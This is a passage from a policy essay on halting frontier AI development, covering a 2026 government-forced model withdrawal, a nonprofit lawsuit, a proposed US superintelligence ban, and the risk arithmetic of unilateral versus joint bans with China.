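The American government has already taken advanced models off the market without a new law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare describes the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

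The 19-day withdrawal shows that a government can quickly stop an American company from offering a model. This was possible partly because people used the models through Anthropic, and the government could not have withdrawn a model that people had already downloaded. The withdrawal also doesn't show that officials could stop a company from training a new model in private, which a ban on development would require.

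The episode supports clear rules more than broad powers. An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" for government access to models before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare concluded that the result was a licensing system in practice. In early November, according to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. A company that doesn't know the standard cannot plan to meet it, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials are treating competitors equally.

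Sanders and Casar's department would at least have to set clear rules. But the president would normally choose its head, who could favour some companies when granting charters. Sanders thinks Trump has "very little understanding" of the issue, yet Trump would set up the department if the bill passed soon.

Lawsuits are another way to seek a halt. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' leaders. Chatbot subscribers were already suing four of the five companies over their leaders' support for a slowdown.

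A judge could order a halt without waiting for Congress. But private plaintiffs under California's main unfair-competition law have to show that they have lost money or property, which is hard to do before a catastrophe happens. The judge would also have to decide which models were too advanced and when work could resume, with fewer technical staff than a regulator has.

### A ban in one country

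If the United States banned superintelligence permanently and obeyed its own law, the earlier formula would lose its second term, because the participants would never launch. The remaining risk is

**total risk = L × u**

where L is now the chance that someone elsewhere ever builds superintelligence. With the earlier illustrative numbers, launching today carries a 10% risk and an outsider's system carries a 20% risk. The ban is then safer than launching today only if L stays below 50%. With leakage of 2% a year, L reaches 50% after 34 years. With leakage of 20% a year, it takes about three.

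An American ban would delay superintelligence more than a ban in most other countries, because it would stop the leading developers and leave others without new American models to copy. But the ban would last much longer than the American lead. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Britain has a similar bill. A British ban could disrupt important research at Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but Google could move much of that work abroad.

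The sponsors know that a domestic ban is not enough. Their bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements, and Sanders compares the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. However, the United States began deploying new missiles in Europe in 1983, four years before the two leaders signed that treaty, so Reagan's example supports a joint ban more than a unilateral one.

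The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, also did not endorse the bill. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, wanted "a more measured approach" and had earlier called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and Xi. Stopping first might persuade China that the United States was serious, but American negotiators could then no longer offer to stop in return for Chinese limits.

Congress could instead pass a ban that took effect only when China adopted a matching one and inspectors could verify both. That would answer Marcus's objection to acting alone and give negotiators a specific offer to make. But American companies could continue as before until China accepted, so Congress would still need to limit the pace of domestic development if it wanted any delay before then.
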